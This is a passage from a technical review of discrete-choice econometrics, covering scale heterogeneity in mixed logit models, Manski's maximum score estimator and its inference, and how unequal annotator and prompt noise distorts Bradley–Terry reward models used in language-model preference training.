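The same reasoning applies to the careers of American scientists, which Paul Allison analysed in 1999 and Sarrias revisits. In separate logits for promotion to tenure, each published article has a coefficient of 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. The gap could reflect discrimination, but it could also arise because unrecorded factors play a larger part in women's careers. If that were the only difference, all of the women's coefficients would be the same fraction of the men's. The estimated fraction is 0.46 for articles, 0.74 for years in the job,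 0.86 for the prestige of the department and 0.25 for the selectivity of the scientist's undergraduate college. These fractions differ widely, but the women's estimates are imprecise, and a common fraction of 0.6 is within about one standard error of each of them. The data therefore can't rule out that an article counts equally towards tenure for men and women.

### Scale or taste

Often no recorded variable shows who is noisy. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, let the noise vary randomly between people instead. Their starting point was the mixed logit, in which each person's tastes are a random draw from a distribution that the analyst estimates. Critics of that model had argued that much of the apparent variation in taste was really variation in scale, meaning that all of a person's coefficients are large or small together. In the generalised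 model, person i has the coefficients

θ_i = m_i·β + γ·η_i + (1 − γ)·m_i·η_i,

where β is the average taste, η_i is the person's deviation from it, and m_i is their scale, the inverse of their error standard deviation. (Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1.) Many applications set γ to zero, so that θ_i = m_i(β + η_i). The scale usually has a lognormal distribution with mean 1. On ten data sets, two standard measures of fit, which penalise extra parameters, always favoured a model with random scale over the mixed logit.

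Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that some people's choices are noisier than others' but argue that a random coefficients model cannot measure how much. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so researchers can estimate only the distribution of that product. They demonstrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost.

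| Distribution of tastes | Random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | No | 2 | −11,378.70 |
| Same for everyone | Yes | 3 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | Yes | 5 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,323.86 |

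A large gain in fit from adding a random scale may not mean that people differ in noise. With normally distributed tastes, the random scale raises the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, but with lognormal tastes the gain almost vanishes. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a random scale adds no flexibility to the correlated lognormal model. In the normal case, it changes the distribution to a shape that fits better.

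The fifth and sixth rows describe the same model in two ways, and their log-likelihoods differ only because of simulation error. In the fifth, people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost. In the sixth, the two tastes are unrelated, and some people have large coefficients on both because their choices are less noisy. The data determine the variance of each log coefficient and the covariance between them, but not whether that covariance comes from correlated tastes or from differences in noise.

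Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to the other models in use. With K attributes, a mixed logit can estimate K(K − 1)/2 correlations between tastes. The generalised model usually has one parameter for all of them, which picks up any correlation in the data. For instance, shoppers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans because they like incentives. In the generalised model, this would appear as a difference in noise. Fiebig and colleagues also suggested leaving the constants for each option unscaled, but Hess and Train object that the model then no longer represents scale, because noise affects every part of utility equally.

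A restricted model can still be a sensible choice. Hess and Train cite *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (Keane and Wasi, 2012), which used ten data sets and found that the best-fitting restriction varied among them. Some questions also do not require separating scale from taste, because scale cancels out of ratios of coefficients, such as the value of an hour.

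This cancellation is part of the appeal of models in "willingness-to-pay space", which write utility as

−κ_i·(cost + v_i·hours),

where v_i is the dollar value of an hour to person i and κ_i is their sensitivity to cost. The usual form, preference space, has separate coefficients for cost and hours. Because κ_i multiplies everything in the brackets, many analysts call it the scale parameter. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, a paper from November 2026, rejects that label. κ_i measures how much a dollar matters, and variation in it can reflect taste, noise or both.

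Hess shows that the preference-space and willingness-to-pay-space forms are the same model whenever they imply the same distribution of coefficients. If everyone has the same coefficients, the two forms give identical likelihoods, values of time and standard errors. They are also equivalent when the coefficients are lognormal with unrestricted correlations. They fit differently when analysts assume independence, because that assumption means something different in each form. In willingness-to-pay space, it implies that people who care more about cost also care more about time, whereas in preference space it implies that they put a lower dollar value on an hour. A better fit shows which of these restrictions suits the data, but doesn't measure how noisy people are. Hess notes that applied papers, including one from 2026, still present the two forms as rival models.

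Letting scale depend on recorded variables partly solves this problem. Hess and Rose exempt models that do this, such as Swait and Louviere's, from their criticism, but they warn that such models can still mistake differences in taste for differences in scale. In an example from Hess's paper, an hour is worth twice as much to a rich traveller as to an average one. The rich traveller might care half as much about each dollar, or twice as much about each hour. If both travellers' errors are equally large, the two explanations predict different choices, so the data can distinguish them. But if the rich traveller's errors could be twice as large, the second explanation would predict exactly the same choices as the first.

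## Maximum score estimation

The models in the previous section all need an assumption about how the error varies. Manski's maximum score estimator, which he developed further in 1985, assumes only that the error has a median of zero at every x, so that it favours each option equally often.

### The median restriction

The probability of choosing option 1 is P(ε > −x'β | x). If the index is positive, −x'β lies below the median of the error, so the error exceeds it more than half the time. If the index is negative, the error exceeds it less than half the time. As long as the error's distribution has no gap around zero,

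P(option 1 | x) > ½ exactly when x'β > 0.

The variance and shape of the error can change with x in any way that leaves the median at zero.

In the earlier example, the loyalty scheme raised the index from 1 to 1.5 but doubled the noise, and a probit gave it a negative coefficient. Suppose fares vary and each extra dollar lowers the index by 0.05. Without the scheme, a $20 fare increase brings the index to zero and the train's share to one half. With the scheme, it takes a $30 increase. The scheme is therefore worth $10 to travellers, regardless of the noise, which does not change the fare at which half of them take the train.

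Chen, Lee and Sung (2013), in *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*, give a sufficient condition for the median restriction. The error ε is the difference between two errors, ε₁ and ε₀. If these are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, then ε is symmetric around zero and so has a median of zero.

*Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) shows that inattention can break the link between a zero index and a share of one half. Suppose a fifth of travellers never consider the train. When the index is zero, half of the other travellers take it, so its share is 40%. An analyst who knows this can use 40% as the threshold, which Manski's theory allows. If the analyst keeps the threshold at 50%, the estimates will instead locate the fares at which 62.5% of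 attentive travellers take the train. If the noise does not vary with x, this distorts only the constant in the index, but if it does, the ratios of the coefficients are distorted too.

### Scoring a candidate

The maximum score estimator is the b that predicts the most choices correctly. It maximises

S(b) = (1/n)·Σ [ yᵢ·1{xᵢ'b > 0} + (1 − yᵢ)·1{xᵢ'b ≤ 0} ],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. (Developers often evaluate reward models by the same measure, the share of comparisons that they predict correctly.) The best possible prediction at each x is the option that most people choose there, and β always predicts that option. Any other b has an expected score that is lower by

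E[ |2p(x) − 1|·1{b and β make different predictions at x} ],

where p(x) is again the true probability of choosing option 1.

Suppose six travellers each choose between driving and a train that is cheaper but slower. The index is the dollars the train saves minus v times the extra hours it takes, where v is the dollar value of an hour. For a candidate v, the model predicts that a traveller takes the train if the saving per extra hour exceeds v.

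| Saving | Extra hours | Saving per extra hour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $10 | Car |
| $30 | 2 | $15 | Car |
| $18 | 1 | $18 | Train |
| $66 | 3 | $22 | Car |
| $50 | 2 | $25 | Train |
| $40 | 1 | $40 | Train |

At v = $20, the prediction is wrong for the travellers at $18 and $22, so the score is four out of six. At v = $16 it is wrong only for the traveller at $22, and at v = $24 only for the traveller at $18. The highest possible score is five, which every value from $15 to $18 or from $22 to $25 achieves, so the estimate is a pair of intervals. In larger samples the intervals are narrower but harder to find. With several attributes the search is NP-hard, and Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, know of few exact computations with more than about 1,000 observations.

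The data identify β up to scale only if every other candidate makes a different prediction for some part of the population. The usual conditions, which Chen and colleagues list, are that no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others and that one attribute with a nonzero coefficient varies continuously over the whole real line, whatever the values of the others. If no traveller had a saving between $15 and $25 per extra hour, every v in that range would make the same predictions. A continuous attribute with unlimited range rules out such gaps everywhere, which is more than the estimator needs, because only gaps near the true value matter.

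### Why it converges slowly

Let v be the true value of an hour and v + δ a nearby candidate. The two values give different predictions only for travellers whose saving per hour lies between them, a share of the population roughly proportional to δ. These travellers are almost indifferent, so the majority among them exceeds one half by an amount that is also proportional to δ. The expected score of v + δ is therefore lower than that of v by an amount proportional to δ². In a sample of n travellers, the random part of the difference in scores comes from about nδ of them and has a standard deviation proportional to √(nδ)/n, or √(δ/n). The sample cannot reliably separate the two values until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens when δ is around n^(−1/3).

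The maximum score estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a logit. Kim and Pollard proved this rate in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990). They also showed that, in large samples, the estimator has the distribution of the point where a certain random curve reaches its maximum, which is not a normal distribution. This distribution depends on how the attributes and errors are distributed among people close to indifference.

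No other estimator can converge at the logit's rate under the median restriction alone. Away from the boundary, a choice probability of 70% could reflect a small index with little noise or a large index with a lot of noise, and the median restriction doesn't distinguish them. *Informational content of special regressors in heteroskedastic binary response models* (2016) shows that the data carry no Fisher information about the coefficients, which rules out the logit's rate. This holds even if one attribute is independent of the error given the others.

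The slow rate also invalidates the standard bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the observed data with replacement. Jason Abrevaya and Jian Huang showed this in 2005. The estimator's distribution depends on how smoothly the expected score falls away from its peak, but the bootstrap replaces the population with the observed sample, in which the score is a step function. Seijo and Sen's *Bootstrapping Manski's Maximum Score Estimator* proves that a smoothed bootstrap works. This method estimates the choice probability at each x and changes it to one half wherever it and the estimated β imply different majority choices. It then draws new attributes from a smoothed density and new choices from these probabilities. In the paper's simulations, it did better than the usual alternative of drawing samples much smaller than the original, whose results depend heavily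 on the sample size chosen.

Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, avoid large-sample theory. Suppose a candidate b predicts that 20 particular travellers take the train. If b is correct, each of them does so with a probability of at least one half. The chance that five or fewer take it is then no higher than the chance of five or fewer heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2%, so seeing only five take the train casts doubt on b. Their test combines many such groups, and its error rate is correct in samples of any size.

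*Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) considers data in which observations are dependent because each belongs to two overlapping groups, such as a shopper and a shop, and shocks common to a group affect all the choices in it. The estimator's distribution can then be approximately normal in large samples, but the cube-root result applies when the group effects vanish.

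### Smoothing the score

In 1992 Joel Horowitz proposed replacing the step 1{x'b > 0} in the score with a smooth function K(x'b/h) that rises from 0 to 1. The bandwidth h determines how gradual the rise is. A larger h uses more observations around the boundary, but it also uses people who are further from indifference, which introduces bias. If the error's distribution function has s derivatives and the analyst chooses K to match, the bias is proportional to h^s. About nh observations are close enough to the boundary to matter, so the random error is proportional to 1/√(nh). The two are equal when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2s+1)), and the total error then shrinks like

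n^(−s/(2s+1)).

With s = 2 the rate is n^(−2/5), so cutting the error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data, compared with about 178 times as much with s = 4. The smoothed estimator is approximately normal in large samples, so standard methods of inference, including the bootstrap, work again. Horowitz also showed that, for a given s, no estimator can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

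*Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovers the logit's rate by adding assumptions. It replaces the step with a strictly concave function that does not change with the sample size. One example is the logistic log-likelihood, which turns the estimator into an ordinary logit. The proof requires Ruud's condition. It also requires choice probabilities to depend on the attributes only through the index, which excludes the loyalty scheme. The result therefore offers no faster way to deal with noise of unknown form.

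### Recovering choice probabilities

Maximum score estimates show which option most people prefer and the ratios of the coefficients, but not how large the majority is. Chen and colleagues consider this a drawback because it leaves the partial effects of the attributes unidentified. In the first railway example, maximum score could establish that an hour is worth $20 and that most travellers drive, but not how many would switch after a fare cut.

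Khan (2013), in *Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions*, found a way to estimate the probabilities as well. Take any choice probability p(x) that satisfies the median restriction and define

s(x) = x'β / Φ⁻¹(p(x)).

The numerator and denominator always have the same sign, because p(x) is above one half exactly when the index is positive. So s(x) is a positive number, and rearranging gives

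p(x) = Φ(x'β/s(x)).

(Where the index is zero, p(x) is one half and any positive s(x) works.) Every model with a zero median is therefore indistinguishable from a probit whose error variance is an unrestricted function of the attributes. The function s(x) need not be the true standard deviation of the error, since it also absorbs any departure from the normal shape. Rainey's simulations showed why that is a problem when measuring the noise, but it does not harm estimates of β or of the choice probabilities.

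In *Distribution-Free Estimation of Heteroskedastic Binary Response Models in Stata*, Blevins and Khan (2008) explain how to fit such a model. They write the probability as Φ(x'b·exp(l(x))), where l is a polynomial in the attributes, and choose b and l to minimise the squared prediction errors. They add terms to the polynomial as the sample grows. If the choice probability has two continuous derivatives, the estimate of b converges at the rate n^(−2/5), the same rate as Horowitz's estimator.

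In a simulated example, 2,000 people have uniformly distributed errors whose spread depends on both attributes. The true coefficient of the first attribute, relative to the second, is 0.3. With a linear l, the estimate is 0.289, with a standard error of 0.041. Adding squares and a product of the attributes gives 0.306, with a standard error of 0.088. In this sample the simpler variance function was accurate enough, and the extra flexibility more than doubled the standard error. The loss of precision would probably be greater with more attributes, because an unrestricted s(x) is as hard to estimate as the choice probability itself.

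### When every attribute is discrete

As in the single-index model, if no attribute varies continuously, even unlimited data usually narrow the coefficients only to a range. The table in the previous section showed the train's share with and without a loyalty scheme and a discount, and all four shares were above one half. The median restriction therefore implies only that the index is positive in all four cases, which is possible whether travellers like the scheme or dislike it.

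Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, study a case with a constant α and one dummy whose coefficient is fixed at 1. If α is positive, the index is positive for both values of the dummy, and the data show only that α > 0. If α is between −1 and 0, the data show only that it lies in that range. But if α is 0, half of the people whose dummy is 0 choose option 1, so the data identify α exactly.

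Maximum score cannot use that information. The share in any sample is likely to be slightly above or below one half, so the estimate jumps between "α is positive" and "α is between −1 and 0", and more data do not stop the jumping. Khan and colleagues propose computing the estimated set in many resamples and keeping the values that appear in it often enough. They prove that this approach, based on the quantile of a random set, converges to the right set whether or not the data identify a single value.

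Horowitz and Lee accept the range and ask which decisions it supports. They use an experiment in which employers rated 2,880 hypothetical résumés. The outcome is whether the employer's interest in hiring the candidate was at least 5 out of 10. The index is

GPA + β₂·(top internship) + β₃,

where GPA is the candidate's grade average, in six groups from 3.0 to 4.0. With the internship dummy this makes 12 cells. In each cell, the majority gives one inequality. Without a top internship, most employers were uninterested at a GPA of 3.4 and interested at 3.6, so β₃ lies between −3.6 and −3.4. With one, the change came between 3.0 and 3.2, so β₂ + β₃ lies between −3.2 and −3.0. Together these imply that a top internship is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 grade points.

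With more attributes, a computer can find the bounds by solving two linear programs, one minimising β₂ and the other maximising it, subject to all the inequalities. Standard software solves these quickly even for large problems. To allow for sampling error, Horowitz and Lee drop the inequality for any cell whose share is not clearly above or below one half. This widens the interval for β₂ to between −0.2 and 1.0, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for a logit.

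The same programs can bound the index of any candidate, including one with a combination of attributes that no résumé in the data had. The employer calls the candidate for an interview if the whole range is positive, and doesn't if it is all negative. If the range includes both signs, the employer can postpone the decision and ask for more information. Horowitz and Lee prove that this rule minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the extra loss compared with knowing the true sign, provided that postponing is no worse than either mistake. If the range includes both signs and the employer has to decide immediately, the employer should choose at random. If missing a good candidate is three times as bad as a wasted interview, the best probability of a call is three quarters.

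Allowing for sampling error, the rule classifies eight of the 12 cells and leaves four undecided. The logit classifies all 12. Its classification differs from the sample majority in two cells, both undecided under the rule, so the data do not show that the logit is wrong there.

In an earlier draft, Horowitz and Lee simulated data like these and compared the rule's decisions with those it would make with unlimited data. With 2,880 observations, the decisions differed in 5.8% of cells when the noise was constant and 15.7% when it was not. Tripling the sample reduced these figures to 0.3% and 0.9%. They also compared following the majority in each cell with a version of the rule that used coin tosses whenever a bound was exactly zero. These differed about 12.5% of the time at every sample size. Horowitz and Lee take this as evidence for using the model, but the coin tosses were used even where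 the true majority was known, and tosses in three of the 12 cells would produce the same 12.5%.

The ranges can stay wide even in very large samples. The same draft analyses whether women in sub-Saharan Africa married at each age from 12 to 24, using more than two million observations. Because few women marry at any one age, the threshold is 12% instead of one half. If the sample shares were exact, a drought would have the same effect on marriage as being one year older, up to the age of 18. After allowing for sampling error and dependence between neighbouring observations, the effect could be equivalent to anything from −1 to 3 years of age.

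### More than two options

Manski's 1975 paper also covers choices among several options. The method relies on a rank-order property: for any two options j and k,

P(j | x) ≥ P(k | x) exactly when x_j'β ≥ x_k'β,

where x_j lists the attributes of option j. One way to score a candidate b is to give it a point for every rejected option that it ranks below the chosen one. If someone takes the train, and b ranks the train above the car and the bus but below the plane, b gets two points. The true β has the highest expected score, because for each pair it ranks the more popular option higher.

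Manski assumed that the errors of the options were independent and had the same distribution. As Komarova recounts, Jacob Goeree and colleagues in 2005 and Jeremy Fox in 2007 noted that exchangeability is enough. Suppose option j has a higher index than option k. If a set of errors leads someone to choose k, then swapping the errors of j and k leads that person to choose j, because j now has the error that made k the best, along with a higher index. Exchangeability makes the two sets of errors equally likely, so j must be at least as popular as k.

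The property fails when some options are close substitutes. Suppose 54% of travellers prefer the bus to the car, and the operator paints half of its buses red and half blue. Travellers who prefer the bus don't care about the colour, so 27% take a red bus, 27% a blue one and 46% drive. The car is now the most popular of the three options, although its index is the lowest. The errors are not exchangeable, because the two buses share the same error and the car has a different one.

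Unequal noise can have the same effect. Suppose two options have equal indices and almost no noise, while a third has an index 0.1 lower and a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The third option is best for 46% of people, and each of the other two is best for 27%. This could not happen with only two options, because the difference between two independent symmetric errors has a median of zero whatever their variances. The multinomial version of maximum score therefore allows noise to vary between people and between choice situations, but not between the options in one situation.

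Inattention is also a bigger problem than in the two-option case, where it only moves the threshold. Komarova shows that with more options, an analyst can tell which index is higher from simple linear comparisons of the shares only if the probabilities of considering each set of options satisfy certain balance conditions. These conditions become more restrictive as the number of options grows. When they fail, opposite rankings can produce the same shares. The analyst can still recover the ranking from the shares if the errors keep the same distribution apart from their location and scale, but must know that distribution and how often people consider each set of options.

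## Unequal noise across prompts and annotators

A Bradley–Terry reward model assumes that the error variance is the same for every annotator and every comparison. When the variance differs, the harm depends on whether it varies with the annotator, the prompt or the response.

### Noise that varies between annotators

Suppose some annotators' choices are noisier than others', and the developer assigns comparisons to annotators at random. As with travellers whose noise is unrelated to the attributes they face, averaging over annotators gives the same increasing link for every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model is wrong only about the link's shape. If half the annotators have logistic errors with a scale of 0.5 and the other half a scale of 2, the better response wins 75%, 86% and 91% of comparisons when the true reward gap is 1, 2 and 3. Inverting the logistic curve gives estimated gaps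 of 1.11, 1.79 and 2.28. The order is right, but the largest gap appears to be about twice the smallest instead of three times. The semiparametric learners that Kallus proposes are designed for this situation, since they assume a common link but not its shape.

Random assignment is essential because if the careful annotators handle all the medical questions, the noise varies with the prompt as well. The noise must also be unrelated to what annotators think of the content, and some evidence suggests that it is not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing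 the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the correlation could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and found 44. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the cases, including every one with generic content. On value-laden content, people mostly seemed to switch between defensible standards, such as treating a neutral answer as balanced one time and evasive another. The sample is small and the classification relied on judgement, but the cases suggest that noise depends on the prompt.

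### Noise that varies between prompts

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt x its own noise scale q(x), so that

P(a beats b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/q(x)).

Multiplying the noise scale q(x) and all the rewards for prompt x by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Comparisons between responses to that prompt therefore cannot separate the reward from the noise scale, and a Bradley–Terry model learns r/q(x). Dividing by a positive number keeps the order of the responses, so best-of-n selection still picks the same response as it would with r.

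Unequal noise is more of a problem when a policy is trained on the learned reward. Suppose two prompts each have two responses with a true reward gap of 1, and the noise scale is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The better response wins 73% of comparisons on the first prompt and 62% on the second, so the model learns gaps of 1 and 0.5. If the reference model produces both responses equally often and τ = 0.1, the trained policy favours the better response by about 22,000 to 1 on the first prompt and 148 to 1 on the second. Training on the true rewards would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 on both.

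A KL budget does not remove the distortion. At the budget that τ = 1 would use with the true rewards, the ideal policy gives the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. The policy trained on the learned gaps gives it 78% of the time on the first prompt and 66% on the second, and its improvement over the reference model is about 5% smaller. The loss is small here, but the noise scales differ by only a factor of two. A true gap of 3 between two pieces of medical advice with a noise scale of 6 produces the same learned gap as a true gap of 0.5 between two page layouts with a noise scale of 1.

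With enough annotators, a developer can know the 62% very precisely even if each annotator was unsure. The smaller gap then reflects how hard each person found the comparison. It gives the developer little reason to doubt the result, or to welcome a policy that moves less where annotators are unsure.

Estimating a common link does not help either, because any increasing link treats a 73% win rate as a larger gap than a 62% one. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares pooling easy and hard prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun suggests learning a second function, V, for how hard each response is to evaluate, and dividing the reward difference by

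√((V(a)² + V(b)²)/2).

Standard reward modelling sets V to 1 everywhere. Learning V can help when responses to the same prompt differ in difficulty. But if V is the same for every response to a prompt, it is q(x), which the comparisons cannot identify. A network would still produce an estimate, but one that depends on the network's design and on how it generalises between prompts.

### Noise that varies between responses

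Some responses are harder to judge than others to the same prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a normally distributed utility with its own mean r and standard deviation s, so the probability that a beats b depends on

(r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²).

This kind of noise can reverse the order of the responses. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 0, and B is a long technical answer that is hard to check. The errors are logistic, with a scale of 1 when annotators compare A with C and 3 in comparisons that include B. Annotators compare each pair equally often.

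| Comparison | True gap | Noise scale | True probability | Fitted gap | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 0.5 | 3 | 54% | −0.035 | 49% |
| B beats C | 1.5 | 3 | 62% | 0.721 | 67% |
| A beats C | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.757 | 68% |

B has the highest reward, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But if each pair is compared once, A wins 1.19 comparisons on average, B wins 1.16 and C wins 0.65. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their wins, so it puts A first. A wins more because it beats C reliably, while B beats both A and C only narrowly. The earlier proof that better options win more often doesn't apply here, because it assumed the same link for every pair and the link is flatter for pairs with B.

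Best-of-n now returns A. At τ = 0.1, if the reference model produces A and B equally often, the policy trained on the fitted scores favours A over B by 1.4 to 1, whereas one trained on the true rewards would favour B by 148 to 1.

Estimating a separate standard deviation for each response takes more data than most developers have. If annotators compare every pair among K responses to a prompt, the data give K(K − 1)/2 probabilities. The K rewards and K standard deviations leave 2K − 2 unknowns, because the level and scale of utility are arbitrary. Three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns, so at least four responses are necessary. Preference datasets often have only two per prompt, so the network has to infer the noise from similar responses elsewhere in the data. Even with many responses, the scale of utility must still be set by convention, separately for each prompt.

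### A reward model with annotator scales

Several researchers have tried to model the noise directly. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a common approach, which multiplies the reward difference by a "rationality" parameter for each annotator. They consider a single fixed value per annotator restrictive, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

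Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead let rationality depend on the annotator's recorded traits z:

P(a beats b) = σ(m(z)·(r(a) − r(b))).

This approach adapts the scale model of Fiebig and colleagues, in which scale varied randomly between people. Here the scale, m, is a linear function of traits such as age, education and religion, and r is a linear function of a language model's final internal state. One coefficient in m is fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling m and halving r would fit equally well. The scale can be negative, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse response.

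The likelihood has a single peak in the reward coefficients when the scale coefficients are fixed, and vice versa, but it can have several when both vary. The algorithm therefore alternates between a gradient step for the reward and one for the scale. If it starts close enough to the true values, the error from stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, and the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With enough steps, the estimates have the same approximately normal distribution as full maximum likelihood, which gives confidence intervals for the reward of any response.

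In simulations where the model was correct, 95% intervals for the coefficients contained the true values 95% to 96% of the time. The intervals had an average width of 2.5 with 200 comparisons and 1.3 with 600, although the true coefficients were all between 0.25 and 0.5. These simulations had five coefficients. The application to PRISM had 2,048 for the reward alone, so theory that treats the number of coefficients as fixed is a less reliable guide there.

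The PRISM data consist of 42,306 comparisons, constructed from the scores that about 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses. Relative to the baseline groups, estimated rationality was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used one directly. The intervals are very narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for people aged 55 to 64), but they were calculated as if all comparisons were independent. Each person contributed about 28 comparisons on average, so the data contain much less information about the effect of age than the intervals imply.

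The meaning of "rationality" is also unclear. The model has one reward function for everyone, so m measures how well that common reward predicts a person's choices. Someone with stable but unusual values would have a low m. Ghafouri and colleagues measured whether annotators were consistent with themselves, and this difference may explain why they found on PluriHarms that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

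Liu and colleagues assume in their discussion that annotators' traits are independent of the prompts and responses. If so, the only problem with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is that its link function has the wrong shape, and modelling the noise scale mainly gives more weight to informative annotators. The assumption may not hold for PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts.

They also tested a cautious form of best-of-n, which picks the response with the highest lower confidence limit for its reward. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the picks on 805 prompts. The cautious version scored higher than the ordinary one in 17 of 20 comparisons (four variants of best-of-n, each with five numbers of candidates). For plain best-of-n, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. Both versions used the same fitted reward, so the gain comes from caution and is no evidence that the scale model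 beats Bradley–Terry. The average score of plain best-of-n fell from 295 to 244 when the number of candidates increased from 40 to 128. It should have risen, so the learned reward also had serious errors.

### Estimating how reliable annotators are

When several people label the same comparison, their agreement gives direct information about noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used a method that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. The method assumes that every comparison has a true label (first response better, tie or second response better). It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table of the probabilities that they choose each label given the true one.

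The algorithm starts with a guess at these tables and calculates the probability of each possible true label for every comparison. It then re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For example, ignoring ties, suppose that two annotators who are each right 60% of the time prefer A, while a third who is right 90% of the time prefers B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, B is four times as likely as A to be the better response, even though most of the annotators preferred A.

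The table's diagonal gives an annotator's chance of choosing the correct label for each of the three true labels, and the annotator's reliability is the average of those chances. Random guessing would score one third. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, the mean reliability was 0.646, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some were below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that these mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. On HelpSteer2 the mean was 0.617. That dataset doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers grouped annotations by their position in the record, and the six scores, from 0.479 to 0.699, are for positions rather than individual people.

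A reliability of 0.646 does not translate into a noise scale. In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance of error depends on the reward gap, whereas the confusion matrix gives an annotator the same error rates on every comparison with the same true label. Huang and colleagues say their scores account for difficulty because the method estimates reliability and true labels together. The tie category may capture some hard comparisons, but their model has no term for difficulty. An annotator who receives mostly close comparisons will disagree with others more often and is likely to look unreliable.

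The researchers then trained language models with DPO on the inferred labels, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. The weight is

½·(tanh(u/λ) + 1),

where u is 1 for full agreement and 0 for an even split, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. An evenly split comparison still gets a weight of one half, so no comparison can count more than twice as much as another. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref, the win rate against a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for length, rose from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the first measure rose by about one point and the second fell by about one.

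Most of Llama's improvement came from the new labels, since its two win rates were still 37.5% and 45.4% without the weights. The method classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally, and the researchers removed ties before training. Simply removing the comparisons where annotators said they were least confident achieved half of the gain on Arena-Hard, but only a fifth of it on AlpacaEval 2.

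Neither step corrects for noise that varies between prompts. A Bradley–Terry model already learns smaller reward gaps where annotators are less sure, and giving those comparisons less weight tends to shift training further towards the easy prompts. Giving them less weight is sensible if annotators disagree because the two responses are about equally good, but harmful if one response is much better and hard to recognise as such.

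### Using only the signs

Maximum score estimation allows noise to vary across comparisons as long as its median stays at zero, but Kallus concludes that this restriction is too weak for language models. Each comparison can have its own link function, provided that responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A 60% majority and a 90% majority therefore both reveal only the sign of the reward difference, so any two reward functions that rank the responses to every prompt in the same way are indistinguishable.

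For example, rewards of 1, 1.5 and 0 for A, B and C fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 0.1, 1.5 and 0. With τ = 1 and a reference model that produces all three equally often, the optimal policy produces A 33% of the time under the first set of rewards and 17% under the second.

A travel study avoids this problem because its index is linear. The same few weights must give the right sign for every combination of fare and journey time, and with enough variation only one set of ratios between the weights can do so. A flexible network can change the size of a reward gap for some prompts without changing any sign. Kallus points out that the usual classes of smooth functions all allow this. Maximum score theory applies if the policy's log-ratios are linear in fixed features, but then the information about the size of the gaps comes from the linear form.

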